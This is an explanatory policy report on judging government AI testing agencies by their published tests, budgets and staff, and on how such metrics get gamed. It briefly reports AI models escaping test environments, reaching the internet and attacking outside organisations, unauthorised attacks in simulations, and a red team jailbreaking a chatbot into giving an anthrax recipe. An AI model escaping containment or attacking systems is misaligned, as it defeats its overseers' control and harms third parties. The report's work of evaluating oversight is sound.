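Developers also test their own models, hire outside experts and pay members of the public for finding flaws. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing around the time UK AISI was attacking them. A company that fixes a flaw the agency reported may already have known about it or been about to find it.

The overlap between testers gives some idea of what an agency adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency finds 12 flaws, the developer's own testers find 30, and six are on both lists. The agency's own contribution is the other six. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total, a method that ecologists use to count animals:

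- Estimated flaws = 12 × 30 ÷ 6 = 60

The two teams found 36 different flaws (12 + 30 − 6), so about 24 probably remain. This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than 60. If the developer had already found almost everything on the agency's list, the agency would be adding little, however long its list was.

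Agencies could publish the necessary figures without revealing how any attack works. Computer security already has procedures for reporting flaws privately and disclosing them later, and in September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored adapting them to AI safeguards. An annual record might have four entries:

| Entry | What the agency would publish | Problem it guards against |
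|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | The number, by subject and severity | Long lists of trivial flaws |
| New findings | How many the developer didn't already know about | Credit for other people's discoveries |
| Fixes confirmed | How many the agency retested and could no longer exploit | Relying on the developer's word |
| Time to fix | The median number of days, including flaws still open | Leaving out the slowest cases |

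The retest should include variations on the original attack, because a developer may block the exact example it received without fixing the underlying weakness. The developer could confirm the agency's totals in its system card, which would give outsiders a second source that could contradict the agency.

The median time to fix a flaw depends on whether open flaws are counted. Suppose a developer fixes four flaws after 1, 3, 10 and 40 days, and a fifth is still open after 60. The median for the four fixed flaws is 6.5 days, but with the fifth included it is 10. Comparing different kinds of flaw would also be unfair, since an engineer may be able to fix a software bug overnight, while retraining a detection program takes longer.

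A quick fix mostly reflects well on the developer, and a slow one may mean that the agency's report was unclear or that the developer didn't care. The number of new and serious findings is a better measure of the agency's ability. That number will fall as safeguards improve, so the record should also give the hours spent looking. An agency learns much more about a model from finding nothing in 300 hours of skilled work than from finding nothing in an afternoon.

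## How do governments compare when scored on outputs?

Anyone who compares governments by their outputs has to decide which records count and how to treat missing ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, attempts this comparison for 24 countries. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese internet conference.

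Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Everyone who wrote it came from a Chinese university, Beijing-AISI or the conference. Dozens of other organisations contributed material or comments, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI.

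### Yes-or-no facts and five tiers

The assessment covers how well prepared a country is for the risks of frontier AI, from its laws to its emergency plans. It has 22 indicators in six groups, and each indicator has a short list of facts to check, 130 in all. The assessors answered yes or no to each fact for each country. They looked mainly for primary sources and recorded each document's publisher, title, date and web address. They counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and actions taken since the start of 2024, such as publishing a report or enforcing a rule.

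The assessors use the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They check the conditions for S first, then work down until the country meets a tier's conditions. They don't add up the yeses or combine the tiers into an overall score for the country, and they ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

Four indicators make up the group on technical safety and evaluation, the one closest to the work of a testing agency.

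| Indicator | What a country needs for tier S | Countries in S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | A national research body or programme, dedicated funding, an official method for assessing risk, and an official research report since 2024 | 11 of 24 |
| Evaluation tools | A public testing tool or benchmark and a public dataset, with regular maintenance and use abroad, plus joint testing with other countries or an official testing platform | 8 to 11 |
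| Adversarial testing | Published red-team results for specific models, published results for whole systems or agents, and arrangements for assessing models before release | 6 to 9 |
| Control of deployment | Approval or filing rules, required safeguards, published access controls, a way to suspend a system, and a real case of restricting one since 2024 | 5 |

The two ranges are estimates from the published percentages. Of the 96 assessments (24 countries × 4 indicators), 34% reached S or A, which must mean 33. Subtracting the 11 and the 5 leaves 17 for the other two indicators. At most nine countries (fewer than 40%) reached S or A on adversarial testing, and no indicator in the group did better than safety research.

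Countries did much better on laws and institutions, where 51% of assessments reached S or A. The World Internet Conference suggests that safety research and red-teaming lag because they depend more directly on specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment. A government can pass a law or appoint a coordinator without any of these.

### What a country's tier leaves out

The assessment rightly bases each yes on a document that others can look up, and it doesn't count adopting a rule as carrying it out. It also publishes its criteria, so a reader can redo any single judgement. This check is important because China is one of the 24 countries assessed, and Chinese companies that contributed to the assessment also publish the kind of documents that can earn China a yes.

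A country's tier is a poor guide to the skill of its testing agency. For adversarial testing, the assessors count results from any "domestic institution", and their sources include company system cards. A country with no government tester could therefore reach tier S if a company published red-team results for its own model, a university tested an agent, and a law required an assessment before release.

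The American tier for adversarial testing could stay the same even though the government told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing system cards after the halt, and CAISI's earlier reports also fall within the period being scored.

UK AISI has published plenty of results on named models and agents, but Britain might not get credit for testing models before release, because UK AISI does this by agreement and the sources listed for that fact are legal databases. If the assessors accept only legal arrangements, Britain gets an A instead of an S. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, counts as a testing tool, but the fact about foreign use covers only benchmarks and datasets, so a strict assessor might give no credit for the Americans' use of it.

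The scoring also counts EU law separately from the people who enforce it. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the AI Act, but the EU AI Office, which enforces the parts that cover frontier models, has no entry because the EU isn't a country.

The assessors mark a fact "no" when they can't find evidence for it, and they acknowledge that the evidence may still exist. Missed evidence matters more in the top tier, where a country has to meet every condition. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country meets all of them and the assessors have an 80% chance of finding each document. They would find all three needed for adversarial testing about 51% of the time (0.8^3), and all five needed for control of deployment only 33% of the time (0.8^5). With a 95% chance, the figures would be 86% and 77%. A country with badly organised websites could easily look less capable than it is.

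The tiers also don't measure quantity or quality. One red-team report from 2024 counts as a yes, just as 20 reports in 2026 would, and nobody checks whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

### Comparing named agencies

Comparing individual agencies avoids mixing government work with company work. The table below gives an example, with its date, of each kind of output for the four agencies with the most to compare. "None found" means the public record appears to contain no such output, and a blank means the answer is unknown.

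| Output | UK AISI | American centre | EU AI Office | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a named model | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | None found | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 (joint) |
| Confirmed pre-release test | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 (with UK AISI); later ones not named | None found | |
| Maintained public tool that others use | Inspect, 2024 onwards | Fixes to AgentDojo, February 2025 | None found | Project Moonshot, 2024 (outside use unclear) |
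| Technical paper | Study of token budgets, July 2026 | Statistics of AI tests, early 2026 | None found (legal and policy studies only) | |
| Joint exercise | Agent testing, July 2025; Kimi K3, July 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024; Kimi K3, July 2026 | Agent testing, July 2025 | Agent testing, July 2025 |
| Documented fix by a developer | OpenAI's biological safeguards, September 2025 | Flaws in ChatGPT Agent, September 2025 | None found | |

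UK AISI has strong evidence in every row, most of it recent. The American centre also has some evidence in every row, but half of its entries date from 2025 or earlier. That fits what is publicly known about the halt, so the age of the entries reflects the centre's freedom to publish more than its skill.

Adding up the filled cells would be a mistake. The Kimi K3 report appears in two rows for the American centre and one for UK AISI, so a total would count one week's work three times. The rows also differ greatly in value. An agency can help a developer fix a dangerous flaw only if it finds something the company hadn't fixed, but it can join an international exercise and contribute only translations.

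### Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and China

Singapore built its institute on an existing research centre and still produced results early. By late 2024 it had red-teamed a frontier model, which CFG contrasted with the EU's slower start. It then led the fraud and privacy part of the July 2025 exercise on agents. Organising tests across several governments takes skill, so this is better evidence of ability than the testing sandbox that Singapore's media and technology regulator announced in October 2023. An announcement doesn't show who used the sandbox or what they found.

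Japan's institute helped lead the exercise on safety rules in different languages and took part in the later one on agents. In 2024 CFG described the institute's role as working out how to design and carry out evaluations, and its incident guidance fits that role. Japan's record as a country is longer because it includes work by other bodies. The economy ministry, for example, published a new version of its AI guidelines for business in March 2026. A country assessment can credit Japan for those guidelines, but they aren't evidence about the institute.

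South Korea presents the same difficulty. Its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, but the law is not evidence of how well Korean staff can test models. The country's institute took part in the agent exercise and published a summary of the language exercise. The summary shows that its staff understood how translation and automatic grading can go wrong.

Canada took part in the agent exercise, and the network published the results when it met in Vancouver. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, helped launch the shared library of Inspect tests, but it isn't the government's testing agency. Crediting its work to that agency would repeat the mistake of the country tiers.

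Some of France's testing skill now appears in the EU's record. The two bodies behind the French institute, Inria (computer science) and LNE (measurement and testing), planned in 2024 to develop new evaluations and run regular testing campaigns, according to CFG. LNE has since joined a group of contractors that will test hacking risks for the EU AI Office, so it may do important work that is never credited to France.

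China also has public testing work, but the organizations behind it are hard to classify as government agencies. Beijing-AISI has published a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published version 2.0 of a framework for managing frontier risks. These documents show that Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, but judging a state tester would require reports on named models and a clear account of which body ran the tests and on whose authority.

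### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any agency in the table and the least testing on record. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have allowed it to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations of their models and ask for corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that uses these powers started with 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

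The office began using these powers quickly, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ("GPAI" is the EU's abbreviation for general-purpose AI.) Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the companies that received them.

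Two incidents that summer gave the office a harder case. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

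The Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests its staff are following the technical research.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December the office had announced no investigation and imposed no fine.

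The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both hacks happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the case as a test of the law's reach. In Stanciuc's account, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the office loses that argument, the outcome will clarify its legal powers but give outsiders almost no evidence of its ability to test models.

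The requests are decent evidence that the office can spot gaps in a company's account, but weak evidence that it can test a model, because the companies do most of the technical work of answering. The office has been able to run its own evaluations since August, and there is no public sign that it has completed one. But four months is a short time, and regulators usually keep open cases confidential.

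### Evaluation work the EU has contracted out

Much of the office's testing capability will come from contractors. In a tender notice, the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the office sought outside help with monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The tender was worth €9.08 million and had six parts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover one kind of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society.

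FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the part on weapons. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists the group's work for the next three years: holding workshops with the office to model how an attack might happen, setting risk thresholds, developing tests, trying to get models to give dangerous help, and briefing the Commission on new developments. The group has also promised the office assessments of frontier models, which are the output most like a UK AISI report.

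The contractors for hacking became public later, on 10 November 2026, when the consulting company Capgemini announced that it would lead that group with LNE and another consultancy, Wavestone. The group will develop evaluation tools and methods for checking compliance, and will assess models when the office asks (Woollacott's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (2026)). The office's powers had begun more than three months earlier, so it may have been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking before its main outside experts on the subject had started work.

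A government can hire contractors and still be good at testing. UK AISI used the security company SpecterOps to help build Zero Energy, then published the results under its own name, so readers could judge the test. The EU's new tools will stay private to the Commission, so outsiders won't be able to judge the contractors' work or the EU AI Office's ability to direct it unless the office publishes some results.

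The contracts also make agreement between governments less reassuring. SecureBio (2026), a member of the FAR.AI group, has announced that it will develop biological tests for the EU, and it had already won a contract for such tests from CAISI. If European and American tests both found a model safe, the model might be safe, or the same specialists might have overlooked the same danger in both. Someone who knew only which agencies ran the tests could mistake the results for independent.

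In 2024, CFG suggested that the office might do better to concentrate on enforcing the law and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps a European equivalent of the physics laboratory CERN. The tender moves some of the technical work outside the office but does not create an institution that would publish it.

### What the EU AI Office has published

The office's best public evidence of testing skill is the July 2025 exercise on agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The office needed competent engineers to match the set-up used by the British and Australian teams. But the results were joint, and the two models were anonymous.

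Its other publications are mostly about how companies and outside experts should do the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal study of the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. It explains who within a company should own, oversee and check its risks, and includes a detailed checklist. A separate group of companies that signed the code has met to discuss how to forecast dangerous capabilities and recognise harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. This work could change what developers do, perhaps more than a test report would. It is evidence of the legal and policy skill a regulator needs, but shows very little about the ability to test models.

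Some Europeans also doubt that the office can check what companies tell it. An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare, so the EU should become able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Martino Lena sees a further gap in that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law doesn't make them disclose these as decisions.

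A published evaluation under Article 92 that named the model would remove much of this doubt. It would also be checked in a way that no British or American report has been, because a company that stood to lose 3% of its turnover would have good reason to hire experts to find mistakes in the office's test, and could challenge the decision in court. A test that held up under this scrutiny would be better evidence of competence than a long list of voluntary reports.

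The office is also considering embedded evaluation, which could produce much deeper tests. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving independent evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They might see models that the developer never plans to release, as well as monitoring systems and records of incidents. On 27 November the office announced an online workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. Hungary has proposed a related idea, placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

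One question for the workshop is how to judge evaluators whose earlier work is confidential, which is also the main difficulty in judging the AI Office. Another is whether a regulator such as the office could grade evaluators, which it would be better placed to do if it had shown that it could run such tests itself. In an earlier European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office covered the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, though setting these requirements is easier than meeting them.

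Workshop participants will also discuss what embedded evaluators should be free to publish, including what access a company refused them, and how long a company may delay or censor a report. If the office turned their answers into rules, outsiders could learn far more about tests of models sold in Europe, even if the office published none of its own tests.

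## Do outputs reveal competence better than headcounts?

The EU unit that enforces the rules on frontier models started with 36 people, and the American testing centre probably has about as many. But the American centre has published tests of several named models, while the EU AI Office has published none. Comparing only their staff would miss this, the main difference between them. Outputs look like much better evidence of competence in this case, but one example makes the general argument for them seem stronger than it is. An agency that knows people will judge it by its outputs can also produce more of them without improving its work.

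### Budgets and staff in 2026

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Two press comparisons of the budgets differ, but both are roughly right. ABC News carried the Associated Press's figure that the American centre gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer reported in the summer that the British institute had almost six times the American funding. At the exchange rate The Star used, the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the American centre's $10 million. But the American centre also had a $10 million loan from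 a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Adding half of the loan brings the American total to $15 million, and the British budget is 5.9 times that.

Staff numbers are less certain. The Star put the British institute's whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, although the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies around 30 people at the American centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI would cost about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computing power or contractors.

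| | UK AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical | About 30 in all (estimate) |
| Top of the ordinary pay scale | £145,000 (about $195,000) | About $195,000 |
| Money to come | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 | $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |

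Even official budget figures need careful reading. The extra money for the British institute, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), would nearly triple its annual budget if it covered one year, but raise it by only 45% if it covered four. The American centre's $10 million is a maximum. The congressional wording, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, allots the centre "up to" that amount out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research. Other NIST staff may help the centre without appearing in its budget.

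### The argument for outputs

The case for judging agencies by their outputs has three premises:

1. A staff total hides how skilled the staff are, how long they stay and what equipment they have.
2. An agency needs skill, experience and equipment all at once to produce a good test of a new model.
3. Outsiders can check the test.

If all three are true, a good test report is better evidence of competence than a staff total.

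A headcount doesn't measure skill, turnover or equipment. Transformer describes CAISI as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. A count of 30 people doesn't show that. An agency that loses ten experienced testers and hires ten new graduates has the same headcount. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which a staff total also leaves out.

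These objections apply to crude headcounts, though, not to inputs in general. A better list of inputs could include each team's specialities, average staff tenure, available computing power and access agreements with developers. IFP's study of CAISI goes some way towards this by listing the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre and estimating the people and computing power each would need. An observer who knew an agency's actual resources in that much detail could judge it fairly well without reading its test reports.

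The claim that outputs need everything at once is true of a difficult new test but less true of an old one. A much smaller team than the one that built Zero Energy could run it again, perhaps after its designers had left. Agencies can also rely on tools built elsewhere, as CAISI does by running its tests on Britain's Inspect. So an output shows that the necessary skills existed somewhere at some point, but not that the agency has them now.

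New tests are better evidence of competence partly because they are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that someone had asked it for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the American centre's annual appropriation, so an agency with little money has a strong reason to keep running the tests it already owns.

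Outsiders can check some outputs but not private tests, and The Star reports that UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private. Inputs are easier to check, because legislators vote on budgets in public and auditors review the spending. But confirming that an agency spent £66 million doesn't show whether its staff can test a model.

Outsiders can also judge an agency by watching its staff work, without relying on its budget or reports. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter, whose article The Star reprinted, watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name, so readers can't repeat the attack, but the reporter saw the staff carry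 it out.

The three premises support the conclusion that a recent, difficult and checkable test is better evidence of competence than a headcount. They don't show that outputs are better evidence than a detailed account of inputs, which governments rarely publish.

### What inputs reveal that outputs don't

Outputs record what an agency did, but a government may care more about what it could do in an emergency. Suppose two agencies each publish ten good reports a year. One needs all 30 of its testers to produce them, while the other has 60 testers and keeps half on longer projects. Their published records look the same, but when three developers release models in the same week, only the second agency can reassign testers to help.

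The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an emergency of this kind. IFP reports that the White House hastily set up a task force and officials called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. The federal cyber defence agency still had no access weeks later. UK AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Star, and was the only government body outside the United States that had the model. Spare staff would help explain that speed, but so would early access.

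Inputs also change before outputs do. The extra £120 million announced on 24 October can't have influenced the Zero Energy report of 1 December, because the money first has to pay for new people, who then have to build new tests. Similarly, the American centre lost staff in 2026, but the resulting gap in its tests might not be noticeable until well into 2027.

Inputs such as hiring have sometimes given accurate early warnings. The EU AI Office was slow to hire in 2024, and its testing record is still thin, though this may be because it couldn't demand access to models until August 2026.

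Finally, outsiders can still measure inputs when a government bans the publication of results. After the Trump administration told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments, reporters could still find out its budget and count its departing directors. But governments can hide inputs too. The executive order of June 2026 gave the classified side of hacking tests to the NSA, whose budget is secret. CAISI's $10 million is therefore only part of what the United States spends on testing models, and nobody outside government knows how large a part. The British institute's £66 million also understates spending, though by less, because the National Cyber Security Centre provides some of its own staff to help.

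### What each measure would have predicted

At the start of 2026, the British institute, UK AISI, had six to nine times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI. It produced far more research papers, software and published reports on models, but the number of tests didn't follow the same pattern. CAISI's total was more than 40 evaluations and UK AISI's was more than 30 systems. These totals aren't directly comparable, but they clearly don't show a gap similar to the one in budgets.

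CAISI did this cheaply. Its three years of appropriations and its entire loan total $40 million. If it had spent all of that on the 40 evaluations, each would have cost about $1 million on average, but it spent some of the money on guidance and other work, so the actual cost was lower. Nothing in the budget indicated that CAISI's staff would find two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

The comparison makes CAISI look somewhat more efficient than it is, because CAISI saved money by using Inspect and shared the work on several tests with UK AISI. UK AISI's budget also pays for things that CAISI does little of, including more than £15 million in research grants. Dividing the budget by the number of tests would treat that spending as waste.

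CAISI's public assessments of American models stopped in June after the order, though its budget stayed the same. An observer relying on inputs would have neither predicted nor noticed the change. Outputs would have revealed it at once, though an observer relying on them might have blamed the staff.

Two agencies are too few to settle which measure is better, because even a meaningless measure would rank them in the expected order half the time. Five agencies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a match would be unlikely to be luck. The British and American agencies also aren't independent cases, since they run joint tests and share software.

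Comparing inputs with outputs shows only whether they agree, however many agencies are included. When they disagree, deciding which is right requires a separate measure of competence, such as blind proficiency tests, and no organisation runs these for AI agencies. A large budget may also partly reflect good outputs in the past. The British government announced the extra £120 million after the institute had built a strong public record over three years.

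### Why people expect measured outputs to go wrong

No government is known to set its testing agency's budget by the number of reports the agency publishes. If one did, the agency would have a reason to produce whatever the government counted. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe this problem.

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, noticed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. For example, a central bank might see that the money supply and spending rise together, and try to limit spending by limiting one measure of money. Banks and their customers then switch to forms of money outside that measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

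Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a stronger claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more a number is used to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. For example, Campbell thought the main effect of President Nixon's campaign against crime was that police left some crimes unrecorded and put others into less serious categories.

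Goodhart's law concerns a measure becoming less informative, while Campbell's law adds damage to the work being measured. Either could happen to a testing agency. If it counted one model's biology and hacking tests as two evaluations, the total would become less informative, but the tests would be just as good. If it abandoned a difficult biology study to finish three easy question sets, the public would be less well protected.

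How serious the danger is depends on how much an agency's superiors can see. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted government agencies in *Bureaucracy* (1989) by asking whether managers can observe what staff do from day to day and whether they can observe the results. (Wilson called the daily work "outputs", so the word meant something closer to activities than to finished reports.)

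- In a production organisation, such as a tax office, managers can observe both the work and the results.
- In a procedural organisation, such as an army in peacetime, they can watch the work but can't tell whether it will succeed.
- In a craft organisation, such as an army in battle, they can't easily watch the work, but they can see the results.
- In a coping organisation, such as a school, they can't readily observe either.

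A testing agency is mostly a procedural organisation to its own managers, who can read the transcripts and watch the staff but can't see the attacks that a warning prevented. An agency that publishes nothing is closer to a coping organisation to the public, who can see neither its work nor the results. Detailed test reports let outsiders see some of the work, which is a good argument for requiring them.

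Wilson also warned that in many agencies, work with measurable results drives out work whose results nobody can measure. A target for the number of AI tests would therefore push an agency towards hacking tests and away from biology tests, as short release windows probably do already.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. The time the FDA took to review each drug became a measured output.

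Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA drug approvals bunched together in the weeks just before review deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

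If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would make the rate about 10% for drugs approved near a deadline. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate of 5.5 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff checked the study against the agency's records and replied in the same journal, disputing some of the data and reporting no statistically significant link. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and maintained that the pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of researchers published a longer analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

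The bunching is hard to dispute, but its effect on safety is less certain. A drug with difficult safety questions may take longer to review and so be more likely to reach the deadline, in which case the deadline didn't cause the safety problem. The fees and deadlines also got useful drugs to patients sooner, and a fair judgement has to count that.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a target for tests finished before release. A developer's release date is already a deadline, and an agency that must report high coverage would have a reason to sign off tests with questions still open. A government could look for the same bunching by comparing tests finished in the last two days before release with the rest. If later testers found that the last-minute tests had missed more capabilities, the target would probably be doing harm.

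### Targets in English health care

Bevan and Hood (2006) examined a much harsher system in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. From 2001 the British government gave each hospital and ambulance organisation in England an annual rating of zero to three stars, based largely on targets, and published the results. Managers of the worst performers could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood compared the reported figures with evidence from inspectors, auditors and surveys of patients.

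Reported performance improved a great deal. One target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some services managed only about 40%, but afterwards even the worst reported nearly 70%.

Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but the figure was 77% in an independent survey of patients.

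The targets also harmed patients they didn't cover. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, its staff recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result.

Bevan and Hood complained that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real, because the government had put far more effort into setting targets than into auditing the results. They did not conclude that targets had achieved nothing. Their study relies on cases that inspectors happened to uncover, so it can't show how common cheating was across the health service.

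### How an agency could game its numbers

A testing agency could make its performance look better in at least four ways, none of which requires writing a false statement.

- It could choose easy models. Open-weight models and minor updates are simpler to get hold of than a major unreleased model, but each adds one to the total.
- It could split its counts, reporting each subject or version as a separate evaluation.
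- It could make the tests shallow, replacing uplift studies with automated question sets.
- It could soften its findings to keep access. A developer who dislikes a report can refuse to share the next model, so an agency that needs a high total has a reason to write gently.

Softened findings would be the hardest for outsiders to detect, because they can't see earlier drafts. There is no public evidence that either leading agency has softened its findings, and OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed UK AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations.

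Models' benchmark scores are already open to Goodhart's law. One expert told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it. An agency that kept using such a benchmark would report precise results that meant very little, even if its staff were honest.

### Can anyone stop the gaming?

Using several indicators helps because a trick that improves one often makes another look worse. Splitting one evaluation into several raises the count but lowers the expert time spent on each. Choosing easy models raises the total but leaves gaps in the list of major releases tested. This works only if the agency publishes all the figures, and even then it could settle for a mediocre standard on each.

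Outside audits are more powerful. Suppose an agency ran 20 tests in a year, four of them carelessly. Auditors who picked five of the 20 at random and examined them closely would find at least one careless test about 72% of the time. If they picked ten, the chance would be about 96%. The agency shouldn't know in advance which tests the auditors will choose. Bevan and Hood made a similar recommendation for health care, where managers knew exactly what the government would measure and when.

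Auditors also need to measure quality. They could rerun a test with a much larger token budget and see how far the score rises, or give the agency a disguised model as a proficiency test. They could also ask the developer's engineers, in confidence, whether the agency found anything they had missed. These checks take expertise, so an audit office would need to hire some of the same scarce experts as the agency.

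The simplest protection is to keep the stakes low. A legislature can read an agency's reports, ask questions about them and then decide on the budget, without a formula that pays for each test. English hospitals had far more reason to cheat than an agency that only has to explain itself to a committee. However, an agency may ignore an assessment that has no consequences.

Judging governments by inputs instead of outputs would not end the gaming. An agency could relabel policy staff as technical staff, and a government could announce the same money twice. Gaming inputs may do less harm, since it gives no one a reason to run a worse test, but the public also learns less from accurate input figures than from accurate output figures.

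### Proposals for judging American testing

IFP's proposal relies most heavily on inputs. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its duties and $84 million for all of them. The larger figure includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring models and running the tests. These estimates are useful for deciding what to fund because they connect money to particular tasks, but they are less useful for judging performance, since an agency could receive all $84 million and spend it badly.

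IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share of total government spending, but that comparison is a poor guide because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the government testing it.

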